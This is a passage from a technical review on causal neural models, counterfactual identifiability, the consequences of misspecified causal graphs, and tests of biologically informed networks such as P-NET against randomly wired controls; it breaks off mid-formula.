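This method assumes there are no hidden common causes. Yang, Ejaz and colleagues drop that assumption in *A Characterization of Latent Variable Causal Models Consistent with Observational Data* and also cover counterfactuals. Their model has extra masks that let training switch possible common causes on or off. In an example with four variables, it has 11 noise inputs, one for each variable and seven for causes that two or three variables might share. Allowing for hidden causes adds models that might be true, so the bounds can only widen or stay the same.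 Both methods take the equivalence class as known, so a mistake in learning it from the records would carry over into the bounds.

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

Experiments can answer questions about interventions, but some counterfactual questions cannot be answered even after every possible experiment. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2023) illustrates this with a casino that has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each day the casino predicts from a customer's mood which machine the customer will play, and sets that machine's chance of paying out to 0.4. It sets the next machine in the cycle to 0.6 and the previous one to 0.2.

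If customers are equally likely to play each machine, 40% of them win. If an experimenter assigns the machines at random, 40% still win, because the average of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 is 0.4. An honest casino whose machines all pay out with probability 0.4 would produce the same records and experimental results. But a customer who chose machine 2 would have won on machine 0 with probability 0.6 in the scheming casino and 0.4 in the honest one.

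In the scheming casino, the customer's mood affects both choice and winning, so a graph with an arrow from choice to winning and no common cause excludes it. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim prove that neural causal models built from a graph obey every counterfactual constraint the graph implies. They also extend the search for the largest and smallest answers to counterfactual questions, and to data from any mixture of records and experiments. Even a correct graph can leave a counterfactual question undetermined, which matters to anyone trying to explain a network's predictions.

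### What if the person had not smiled?

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study when observational data can determine how a prediction would have changed if something about the case had been different. They call a design causally interpretable for a question if all models of that design that produce the same observational data give the same answer.

In one example, a network predicts whether people will find a face attractive from three named features: smiling, high cheekbones and gender. Smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. The network predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. A photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, so the prediction is "attractive". If he had not smiled, the prediction would have been the same only if his cheekbones had still looked high.

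Two accounts of how smiling relates to high cheekbones fit the same data. In the first, whether a person's cheekbones would look high without a smile is independent of whether they would look high with one. In the second, only the 60% of people with a certain trait, such as a type of bone structure, can have cheekbones that look high. The trait is enough when they smile, but without a smile they also need a second trait, which half of people have.

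| | Unrelated | Shared trait |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones among people who smile | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High cheekbones among people who don't | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Probability that this man would still get "attractive" without a smile | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the accounts are unrelated, the man's high cheekbones in the photograph don't help predict how he would look without a smile, so the answer is the general rate of 0.3. If there is a shared trait, the photograph shows that he has it and only the second trait is uncertain, so the answer is 0.5. An earlier version of the paper by Hwang and colleagues gives 0.2 instead of 0.3, but its stated probabilities also imply 0.3.

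Asking people to smile or not to smile would not show which account is right, because both predict the same rates. Other accounts that fit the data give answers as low as 0. None can give an answer above 0.5, because only 30% of people have high cheekbones when they don't smile, half of the 60% who have them when they do.

We know the network's rule exactly, so we know it will predict "attractive" if a user changes the "smiling" input to 0 and leaves the cheekbones input at 1. The uncertainty arises because the question is also about the man, whose cheekbones might change with his smile.

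### The criterion

Let *T* be the set of features that the predictor uses and *W* the set of features that the question changes. A descendant of *W* is any variable that a member of *W* affects, directly or through other variables. Hwang and colleagues prove that the design is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

$$
T \subseteq W \cup ND(W)
$$

where $ND(W)$ is the set of variables that are not descendants of any member of *W*. The predictor may use the features that the question changes and any features that those do not affect.

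If the criterion holds, changing *W* in the world leaves the predictor's other inputs as they were, so overwriting the inputs gives the right answer. For a photograph *x* and new values *w′*, the formula is

$$
P(\hat{Y}_{w'} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\hat{Y} \mid w' \cap T,\ t \setminus W)\, P(t \mid x)
$$

A feature extractor estimates the features *t* from the photograph. The user replaces those that belong to *W* with their new values, keeps the rest and runs the predictor. If smiling and gender are the only features, the extractor estimates both, and the user sets smiling to 0 and runs the predictor. If cheekbones are also included, the same procedure still produces a number, but it is no longer the answer to the question about the man.

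A network that predicts directly from pixels never meets the criterion, because every named feature affects the pixels. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which whatever makes a person smile also affects the picture in other ways. This cause could be a good mood that also shows in the eyes. One network responds to the smile and another to the mood. If people smile exactly when they are in a good mood, their predictions always match on real photographs. But if a person in a good mood had not smiled, only the first network's prediction would change.

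The same argument rules out any predictor that combines named features with the image. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid bottleneck therefore fails the criterion for every question of this kind, however well it responds to an expert's corrections. Leakage causes the same problem, because a leaky unit also carries information from the pixels.

### The price in accuracy

The criterion leads to a trade-off. The more features a predictor uses, the fewer what-if questions it can answer consistently. In the smiling example, where gender affects neither of the other two features, the possibilities are:

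| Features used | What if the smile were different? | What if the cheekbones were different? | What if the gender were different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | no | no |
| Smiling, cheekbones, gender | no | yes | yes |
| Smiling, gender | yes | yes | yes |

A predictor that uses all three features can also answer a question that changes the smile and the cheekbones together, because the question then specifies how the cheekbones look. (The paper's list of answerable questions leaves this one out and includes changing smile and gender together, which the theorem rules out.)

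Any set of questions has a single largest set of features that the predictor may use. To find it, a designer starts with all the features and removes, for each question, the descendants of *W* that are not in *W*. The designer needs only a list of what the changed features affect, not the full graph. But if the list omits a descendant, the predictor will give consistent answers that are wrong.

Hwang and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial images of coloured digits, some with a bar across the top. The digit affects whether the bar appears, and digit and colour are correlated. The label to predict depends on the digit, the colour, the bar and unrecorded factors. Because the researchers generated the images, they could calculate the true counterfactuals.

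| Features used | Accuracy | Can the data settle "what if the digit were different?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit, colour | highest | no |
| Bar, digit | in between | no |
| Digit, colour | in between | yes |
| Digit | lowest | yes |

The most accurate model had a large error in its estimate of the effect of changing the digit, while the models without the bar gave correct estimates. All four models gave correct estimates for changing the colour, which affects none of the other features.

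For the question about smiling, a predictor that uses only gender is consistent but useless, because its answer is always that nothing would change. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using the largest permitted set of features. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the excluded features add to the permitted ones. Cheekbones might add little to a photograph's other features, but a diagnosis may rely mostly on the patient's symptoms, which are descendants of the disease.

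A designer who needs those features could keep them and report bounds. For the smiling man, the predictor that uses cheekbones would give a probability between 0 and 0.5 that the prediction would still be "attractive". The prediction would therefore be at least as likely to change as to stay the same.

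## What happens when the assumed structure is wrong?

Most of the answers in the previous section depend on the graph being right. Misspecification means that the structure a designer assumed differs from the true one. The assumed graph can miss an arrow, include a false one, reverse one or omit a variable, and an assumed mechanism can have the wrong functional form. The table gives the results of five small examples, worked through below.

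| Mistake | True effect of X on Y | Effect under the assumed structure | Would the records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | 1 | 1.5 | Yes, with the right check |
| Extra arrow | 1 | 1, but less precise | Yes, as a weight near zero |
| Reversed arrow | 1 | 0 | No |
| Omitted variable | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Wrong functional form | 4, when X rises from 0 to 2 | 0 | Yes |

### Missing and extra arrows

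Suppose family income *Z* affects how much tutoring pupils get, *X*, and both affect their exam marks, *Y*. If we measure each variable from its average, we can write

$$
X = Z + U, \qquad Y = X + Z + V
$$

where *Z*, *U* and *V* are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. One more unit of tutoring raises the mark by 1.

If a designer leaves out the arrow from income to marks, the network will forecast marks (*Y*) from tutoring (*X*) alone. The variance of *X* is 2 and its covariance with *Y* is 3, so the best linear forecast has a slope of 1.5. This slope includes part of the effect of income, because pupils who get more tutoring tend to have richer families.

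The records can expose this mistake. In the assumed graph, income affects marks only through tutoring, so income should tell us nothing more about marks once we know the tutoring. To check, we subtract the forecast from the mark and see whether the remainder still varies with income:

$$
\operatorname{Cov}(Y - 1.5X,\; Z) = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5
$$

The assumed graph implies that income and marks have a covariance of 0 for a given amount of tutoring. Their actual correlation under that condition is 0.58, so a few dozen records would usually be enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone runs the check. The network's mean squared error of 1.5 looks bad only when compared with the 1.0 of a network that also receives income.

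How much a missing arrow matters depends on the question. If the designer instead leaves out the arrow from income to tutoring, the network forecasts marks from both variables and gets the effect of tutoring right, but it underestimates the effect of income. An extra unit of income raises the mark by 2, half of it through tutoring. Without the arrow, the network leaves out that half and gives an effect of 1.

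Now suppose that income affects marks only through tutoring, so *Y* = *X* + *V*, but the designer includes a direct arrow anyway. With enough data, the network learns a weight of 1 for tutoring and 0 for income. The estimated effect of tutoring is right on average, but its variance is twice what it would be without the extra arrow, so the designer needs twice as many pupils for the same precision.

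Forbidding a real influence usually does more harm than allowing a false one. A network with an extra connection can still represent the true relationship by setting that connection's weight to zero, but no choice of weights can make up for a necessary connection that is missing.

### Reversed arrows

Suppose exercise *X* affects mood *Y*, with *Y* = *X* + *V*, where *X* and *V* are again independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The variances of *X* and *Y* are then 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. A designer who believes that mood affects exercise could write

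$$
X = 0.5\,Y + W
$$

where *Y* has variance 2 and the noise *W* has variance 0.5. This gives *X* a variance of 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1 and a covariance with *Y* of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as before. Both models imply the same Gaussian distribution, so they fit equally well however many people we survey. But in the reversed model exercise has no effect on mood, so an effect of 1 becomes 0.

An intervention can distinguish the two models, as Cooper and Velasquez (2026) note in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*. If an experimenter set exercise to 1 for a large group, the group's average mood would be 1 under the true model and 0 under the reversed one.

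When the variables aren't Gaussian, records alone can sometimes rule out a reversed model. If *X* and *V* are coin tosses worth +1 or −1, then *Y* is −2, 0 or 2. The noise in the reversed model is *X* − 0.5*Y*, which is 0 when *Y* is 2 or −2 but is 1 or −1 when *Y* is 0. Noise should not depend on the cause, which is *Y* in this model, so we can reject the reversed linear model. A third variable can also help, as in the protein example, where the records ruled out arrows into X from both of the other proteins.

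### Omitted variables and wrong formulas

If nobody recorded family income, the estimated effect of tutoring is again 1.5, but the data can't show whether that estimate is wrong, because a model in which each unit of tutoring raises marks by 1.5, with noise of variance 1.5, fits the data on tutoring and marks perfectly.

Leaving a variable out of the graph is dangerous when it is a common cause, such as something that affects both tutoring and marks. Other omissions can be harmless. If tutoring raises marks by getting pupils to do more homework, a graph without homework still gives the right total effect. Leaving out something that affects only marks just adds noise.

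A wrong functional form is often easier to notice. Suppose *X* is Gaussian with mean 0 and *Y* = *X*² + *V*, but the designer allows only a straight line. The best line is flat, because *Y* rises equally on both sides of zero. The model therefore implies that *X* has no effect, although raising *X* from 0 to 2 raises the average of *Y* by 4. A plot of the errors would show that the forecasts are too low at both extremes and too high in the middle, and a flexible network would correct this by learning the curve.

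Flexibility doesn't help if the training data never include cases where two formulas differ. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) study models that apply the same mechanisms to scenes with different numbers of objects in *Relational Structural Causal Models*. In one of their examples, a car should brake if any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians, or if a pedestrian is crossing in its path, and 20% of drivers do the opposite of what they should. A rival rule replaces "any signal" with "an odd number of signals". The rules agree in every scene where each car has at most one signal. If a car has two signals, both show "walk", and no one is crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the true rule and 0.2 under the rival.

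Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any true model, another model matches it on all the training scenes but differs from it on a new kind of scene. They therefore add a relational causal graph, which specifies how attributes of related objects affect one another, and work out which questions about new scenes can be answered with it. Those answers depend on the graph being right.

### Experiments with corrupted graphs

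Several research groups have taken a simulated system with a known graph, introduced errors into the graph and measured the result. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this for feature attribution, which gives each input of a network a share of the credit for its prediction. Standard methods tend to credit the inputs that the network uses directly. The new method also follows a causal graph, so a gene that regulates other genes gets credit for their effects on the prediction.

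The researchers trained a network to predict how far simulated cells had developed. They scored how highly the method ranked the regulatory genes that drive development, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. With the correct graph, it scored 97.8. The table shows the scores, averaged over five runs, after they changed different proportions of the arrows among the driving genes.

| Change | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
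|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Adding arrows made little difference. Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because training shrinks the added arrows' weights towards zero. Reversing an arrow removes a true one and adds a false one, but it lowered the score far more than the other two changes combined. At 50%, removal lowered the score by about 8 points, addition by about 2 and reversal by 36. This is probably because a regulated gene's activity helps predict its regulator's activity. Training would then keep the reversed arrow's weight, and the wrong gene would get the credit.

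The location of the error also mattered. The simulation includes housekeeping genes, which play no part in development. Corrupting the arrows among these genes did no harm. The score stayed between 96 and 98 even when the researchers removed 75% of the true arrows.

Michiels and colleagues also used artificial data to study missing causes and wrong formulas. Their method assumes that the effects of several causes add up, so its formula is wrong when causes interact. With both causes in the graph, the indirect credit had a median error of about 29%, whether the true effects added up or interacted. When the researchers removed one of the two causes, the error was 74% for interacting causes and 79% for additive ones. The wrong formula did affect the pattern of errors, which followed the product of the two causes when they interacted. Still, omitting a cause appears to have increased the error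 much more than using the wrong formula, though the comparison is rough because the tests with and without the missing cause used different sets of variables.

An experiment on image generation shows why reversed arrows are so harmful. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, want to create synthetic medical scans, but they tested reversal on artificial pictures of handwritten digits, where they knew the true mechanisms. In these pictures, the thickness of the strokes affects their brightness, and brightness affects the digit's colour. The researchers compared three ways of changing one property:

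- the deterministic method keeps all the other properties fixed;
- the undirected method updates the others according to their correlations;
- the causal method updates only the properties downstream of the change.

With the correct graph, the causal method was always the best or statistically tied for best. The researchers then reversed the arrows in the model but kept the same data, and the causal method did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods on each measure. The scores below are log-likelihoods under the true mechanisms, so higher is better.

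| Change made | Property measured | Deterministic | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Brightness, which should change | −7.03 | −4.17 |
| Colour | Thickness, which should stay the same | −2.65 | −5.27 |

When the arrows are reversed, changing the thickness wrongly leaves the brightness unchanged, as in the deterministic method, and changing the colour wrongly alters the thickness, as in the undirected method. A designer with no causal knowledge could have avoided at least one of these errors by choosing either of the simpler methods.

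### When an extra arrow is costly

An extra arrow can make a question unanswerable. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, consider an action and an outcome that share a hidden common cause. Two instruments, which affect the outcome only through the action, help to narrow down the effect. The researchers added false arrows from the instruments to the outcome and recalculated the possible range of the average effect, allowing for limited data:

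| Assumed graph | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| One false arrow | −0.23 | 0.59 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 | 0.67 |

The wider ranges contain the correct one, so neither false graph leads to a false conclusion. But only the correct graph shows that the action helps. Someone using either false graph would have to collect more information before deciding, and might give up on a useful treatment.

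Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the graph is worse than adding one that doesn't, because it can produce a precise but wrong answer. Suppose a hidden common cause affects both an action and its outcome, so a designer uses an instrument *I* to estimate the action's effect. *I* raises the action by 0.5 per unit, the action raises the outcome by 1 per unit, and *I* also raises the outcome directly by 0.5. A designer who leaves out the direct arrow will divide the total effect of *I* on the outcome (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) by its effect on the action (0.5) and get 2 instead of 1. If the variables are Gaussian, the data fit this model perfectly, because the hidden common cause can account for any remaining correlation between action and outcome. The earlier check for a missing arrow worked only because the graph ruled out hidden common causes. With yes-or-no variables, certain inequalities can sometimes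 expose a false instrument.

Extra arrows can also bias an answer when the graph omits hidden causes. Suppose ambitious parents pay for more tutoring and also sign their children up for more clubs, while energetic pupils join more clubs and also get better marks. Clubs affect neither tutoring nor marks. We can write

$$
C = A + E, \qquad X = A + U, \qquad Y = X + E + V
$$

where *C* is clubs, *A* parental ambition, *E* the pupil's energy, and the four variables on the right other than *X* are independent with variance 1. Nobody has recorded ambition or energy. Clubs correlate with both tutoring and marks, so a designer might draw arrows from clubs to each of them. The network then estimates the effect of tutoring among pupils with the same number of clubs. Among these pupils, more ambitious parents tend to have less energetic children, and the estimate falls to 2/3. If the designer had ignored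 clubs, the estimate would have been 1, which is correct.

In this case, the wrong graph would fit the data better. With all three arrows, it can reproduce any Gaussian records of these variables, whereas a graph that leaves clubs unconnected contradicts the correlations. Allowing a false influence is therefore safe only if the rest of the graph is right, or at least includes the hidden common causes. Any extra path from an input also defeats a design meant to keep that input from affecting a decision, as with sex in a loan application.

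### Leaving doubtful relations open

A designer who is unsure about an arrow can leave it unspecified. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal foundation model, a network trained on many simulated datasets so that it can answer what-if questions about new ones without retraining. Along with the data, the user supplies a table with an entry for each ordered pair of variables. The entry is 1 if the first variable is known to affect the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if this is unknown. Users often know some entries from timing alone, because later events can't affect earlier ones.

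In a test with two Gaussian variables, *T* affected *Y* with a slope of 0.25. When the direction was marked as unknown, the model's forecast for an intervention on *T* was an even mixture of the forecasts for the two directions. When given the correct direction, the model predicted the correct effect. When given the wrong direction, it predicted that the intervention would have no effect on *Y*, and nothing in the data could correct this error.

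The researchers then took 100,000 samples from more complex simulated systems, started with complete and correct tables, and corrupted a growing share of the entries. Accuracy fell only gradually when they changed entries to 0, but quickly and substantially when they flipped the signs.

This supports leaving doubtful entries blank, but it doesn't measure the difference between forbidding a real influence and allowing a false one, because the test combines the two errors. Flipping a 1 denies a real influence, and flipping a −1 asserts a false one. An entry of 1 is also a stronger claim than an open connection in a mask, which permits an influence without requiring it. Some of the flipped tables may be impossible, with two variables each affecting the other, so part of the damage could come from inputs unlike any the model saw in training.

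Leaving relations open makes the estimates less accurate. The table below shows the error in the estimated average effect, as a fraction of the true effect, on benchmarks that combine real records with simulated outcomes. The partial table specifies only that the recorded variables account for all confounding. CausalPFN is a specialised model that always assumes this, and the benchmarks satisfy the assumption by design.

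| Benchmark | All relations unknown | Partial table | CausalPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ACIC | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CPS | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| PSID | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

Partial knowledge helped the flexible model on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was PSID, which has very few treated people, and partial knowledge helped there too after the researchers rebalanced the data. CausalPFN, the specialised model, was much more accurate on all four, though Reuter and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training data and the benchmarks. On their own simulated data, the flexible model was slightly better than CausalPFN when the assumption held and much better when it failed.

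The flexible model also loses the missing-path guarantee, because in its most accurate versions the table entries raise or lower the attention between variables by learned amounts without blocking it. Strict masks did worse in the tests even when the graph was correct. A user who needs proof that one variable cannot influence a forecast would still need a strict mask.

Another option is to record which variables are related without assuming a causal direction, as Ibrahim and colleagues' undirected method does. They tested this on chest X-rays, using synthetic images to counteract an artificial link between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They then trained classifiers to detect the condition and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it. For newly generated images, the average AUC was 82.2% with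 the undirected method and 82.3% with the causal one, so ignoring direction made almost no difference.

The classifier was less fair across age groups with the undirected method. On X-rays from another source, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.070, compared with 0.052 with the causal method. The undirected method generates a synthetic patient's age to match the diagnosis, so it produces many healthy young patients and ill old ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the link between age and disease that the classifier learns.

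Being open about uncertainty is most useful when someone can run experiments. Causal Bayesian optimisation uses a causal graph to choose experiments one at a time, looking for the best intervention. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish two ways the starting estimates can fail. The graph may be right but not determine an effect, in which case a sound method starts with a wide range of possibilities and narrows it through experiments. If the graph is wrong, the method can start with a confident but biased estimate. The ranking of several methods changed substantially when the researchers gave them graphs with added, deleted or reversed arrows, or left out a variable.

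A wrong graph can go uncorrected even when the method runs experiments, because the method uses the graph to help choose which ones to run. If the graph lacks the only path from a variable to the outcome, it implies that changing the variable won't affect the outcome, so the method may never run the experiment that would expose the mistake.

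## Does real domain structure do better than random structure?

The experiments with corrupted graphs started from a known true graph. For living cells, biologists have only databases of known relations between genes and pathways, and several groups have built neural networks whose connections copy those relations. To test whether the biological content of this wiring helps, researchers can replace it with random wiring and retrain the network.

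### Networks wired like cells

In 2018, Ma and colleagues published DCell, a network that predicts how fast mutant yeast cells grow. It has a group of neurons for each of about 2,500 subsystems of the cell. According to the Ideker Lab, which developed it, each group takes input only from the groups for its component subsystems. *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling* reports that DCell was trained on 23 million measurements.

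Patients provide far less data. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained a network called P-NET on 1,013 prostate tumours: 680 primary tumours and 333 advanced cancers that resist treatment. P-NET's inputs are each gene's mutations and any extra or missing copies. Each gene's unit connects only to the pathways that include that gene, and later layers combine the 3,007 pathways into broader biological processes. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units has 14 million, so the mask removes more than 99% of the connections.

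P-NET distinguished advanced from primary tumours with an AUC of 0.93. It outperformed a fully connected network with 14 million weights. It also outperformed a smaller fully connected network with as many weights as P-NET, but that difference was statistically significant only with training sets of up to 500 tumours.

Elmarakeby and colleagues then scored every gene and pathway with DeepLIFT, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among a network's units. Several of the top genes, including TP53 and the androgen receptor gene AR, were known to drive prostate cancer. MDM4, which can block the protein that TP53 encodes, was a less expected top gene. In the laboratory, disabling MDM4 slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells. Cells with an intact TP53 gene were also more sensitive than others to a drug that inhibits MDM4 and a related protein.

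The laboratory tests are good evidence for a claim about MDM4 itself, but they don't show that the network's wiring was needed to find it. A simple count would also have revealed that extra copies of MDM4 were far more common in the advanced tumours. Finding known genes is even weaker evidence. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* notes that researchers often present such findings as a sign that a model is biologically plausible, although even untrained networks can produce explanations that look meaningful.

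P-NET has fewer connections per unit than a fully connected network, and its connections are chosen based on biology. Comparing their performance therefore can't show which of these differences helped.

### Replacing the pathways with random links

A random control separates the effect of domain structure from the effect of sparsity. If a pathway's unit receives input from 40 genes, the control gives it 40 genes picked at random. The unit no longer corresponds to anything in the cell, but the network is exactly as sparse as before.

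Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied this control to 15 published models, including P-NET. They trained both versions of each model 20 times, each time splitting the data differently between training and testing. None was significantly better with real pathways, and three were significantly better with random links. The table shows those three, P-NET, and one model whose average was slightly higher with real pathways. The C-index is the share of patient pairs whose survival times a model orders correctly.

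| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| pathDNN | *R*² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

P-NET has a range because Caranzano and colleagues randomised its gene-to-pathway links, its pathway-to-pathway links, and then both.

I would not conclude from this that random links are better. The three significant differences are small, and with 15 models and a 5% threshold, about one such result should turn up by chance. The experiment also doesn't rule out a small benefit from real pathways. P-NET's AUC varied by about 0.02 between runs, so if we treat the runs as independent, 20 of them can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.015 or more. But if anything, the set-up gave the real pathways an advantage, because the training settings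 were chosen for the pathway versions and reused for the random ones. The researchers also tried 30 different random wirings for five of the models and found that the first wiring had not done unusually well by chance.

Caranzano and colleagues tested whether biology at least gives the right number of connections. They varied the share of removed connections from 60% to 99% in the same five models. The biological share was never significantly better than the best alternative, and in two models it was significantly worse. They picked the best alternative by its test results, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor, but a designer could tune the number of connections like any other setting.

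They also compared which inputs the two versions relied on. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, 21 of the 100 most important features were tumour-related according to a database of gene–disease associations, compared with 20 in the version with random links. In two other models, the two versions' feature rankings had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56. So a network can find relevant genes without being given real pathways, because the patients' data contain information about which genes predict the disease.

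This comparison covers only the inputs, which have the same names in both versions. It can't show whether the pathway units represent the pathways they're named after, because a unit with 40 random genes isn't named after any pathway.

### What an importance score measures

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested whether the importance scores of P-NET's hidden units stay the same when the network is retrained. They retrained it 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, and many units kept similar scores. Others did not, and in the last two hidden layers the top unit of the published network came second in the retrained ones. Another model, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between its scores from two trainings ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs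 of trainings produced nearly opposite scores.

Overlapping pathways are one reason for this. Suppose a gene with activity *x* belongs to pathways A and B, and the right output is 3*x*. A network can send 2*x* through A and *x* through B, or all of it through B. Both networks make the same predictions, but A gets most of the credit in one and none in the other. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025) points out that if the relevant mechanism is missing from the database, its signal will travel through another pathway that shares its genes, making that pathway look important.

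Caranzano and colleagues studied the same problem in *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026). They generated noise-free data with one network, the teacher, and trained a student network with identical wiring to reproduce its outputs. The student matched the outputs perfectly but recovered neither the weights from genes to pathways nor the activity of the pathway units. Better databases would not solve this, because the student already had the correct wiring. Nor would averaging the scores of many students, because the outputs contain no information about how the teacher divides the computation internally.

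Scores can also be stable without reflecting disease. Suppose ten genes feed unit A and one gene feeds unit B, and every gene is 1 in advanced tumours and 0 in primary ones. If all the weights into the units are 0.1, A's value is 1 higher in advanced tumours and B's is 0.1 higher. When both units feed the output equally, A's score is ten times B's, although each gene predicts advanced disease perfectly.

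Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET data in which every gene was altered in every advanced tumour and normal in every primary one. The units still received clearly different scores, and the differences were similar each time the network was retrained, so they must have come from the wiring. They also shuffled the "advanced" and "primary" labels so that the labels were unrelated to the tumours. P-NET then did no better than guessing on new tumours, but its units again received reproducible scores, about as large as those from the real labels. The correlation between the scores from the real and shuffled labels was 0.48.

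P-NET adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections each unit has, which would correct the problem in the example with units A and B. But the scores still varied with each unit's position in the whole network, including how many other units can reach it directly or indirectly.

As a correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the two sets of scores on a common scale, averaged each over the retrained networks and subtracted the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. AR kept a high positive score and MDM4 stayed positive, but TP53, one of the top genes in the original analysis, became negative. A large literature shows that TP53 matters in prostate cancer, but its high score in P-NET is not evidence of this, because the gene scores at least as high when shuffled labels leave the network nothing to learn.

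They checked the correction by training P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers separately. Before correction, the scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which is suspiciously high for scores that are supposed to identify what drives each disease. Afterwards the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. We would expect this drop if the correction removes the effect of position, but noisier scores would also correlate less. We also can't use the correction to determine which of two overlapping pathways carries a signal.

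Of the 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels.

### The case for real pathways

Defenders of biological wiring can reply that the databases are at fault, as Caranzano and colleagues themselves suggest. Pathway databases cover only some genes, so a model may lack an important one. They also describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease. On this view, the random controls show that current databases add little to prediction, but better ones might add more.

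Some experiments do favour real links. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers, describes one by Pedersen and colleagues in which P-NET became clearly less accurate with random connections. This contradicts the result of Caranzano and colleagues for the same model, possibly because the two groups randomised the links differently. The review also mentions DrugCell, a successor to DCell that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. Its developers found that its accuracy was broadly similar to that of an unlabelled network of equal depth and sparsity.

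The result of a comparison with random structure can depend on which features of the real structure the random version keeps. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, Evans, Mills and colleagues (2024) used a neural network built from known interactions between drugs, proteins and genes to predict how drugs change gene activity. It performed 24% better on average with the true interactions than with random ones (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%). The random versions had the same total number of links, but not the same number for each molecule. Real biological networks have a few hubs with very many links, so this control removed the hubs as well as the specific interactions. The gain could come from either, and a control that also kept each molecule's number of links would help show which.

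In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random links to a model of cell signalling whose other links came from a database. They then trained the model with a penalty on large weights. When the penalty was strong enough, training shrank the random links more than the database links in all three datasets. This suggests that the database links carry information that the random ones lack. The result is compatible with the finding that fully random networks predict equally well, because random links add little when the real ones are present but may be decent substitutes when they are absent. Nordenstorm and colleagues regard passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model.

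Biological wiring should help most when data are scarce, and a plant study from August 2026 reports such gains. In *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) predicted maize flowering time from DNA, training on a fifth of 693 lines. Their network was more accurate than a standard linear model in most groups of maize. In a second test, they simulated how four substances control shoot growth. The network beat both a linear model and a fully connected network when there were fewer training plants than the 1,600 input genes.

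The main comparisons in that paper don't include a random mask, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the biology and how much from having fewer connections. The original P-NET paper has the same gap.

The simulation provides some of the best evidence that named units can learn to track the quantities they are named after. Training used only the final outcome, yet the units for sucrose, auxin and cytokinins had absolute correlations of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.87 with the true amounts. The correlation for strigolactones was only 0.15. Variation in strigolactones has little effect on the simulated outcome, so training did little to make the unit track them. Kontolati and colleagues explain that their mask connects the right genes to each unit but does not fix the unit's sign or scale, and the signs did flip at random between training runs. The mask was also guaranteed to be correct because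 of how the simulation was built, unlike any mask for a real plant.

Results from networks wired like brains are mixed too. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) found no significant difference in predictive performance between networks with human brain wiring and randomly connected ones. *Brain topology improved spiking neural network for efficient reinforcement learning* (2024) found that a brain-derived wiring did much better than a random one on four control tasks. But the researchers had first picked that wiring as the best of three, so a fair comparison would also use the best of three random wirings.

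### Removing one assumption at a time

Random wiring removes all the specific links at once. A study in physics went further and traced a gain to particular assumptions. A Hamiltonian neural network predicts the motion of an object by learning a single function *H*(*q*, *p*), intended to be its energy, where *q* is position and *p* is momentum. It then calculates the motion from

$$
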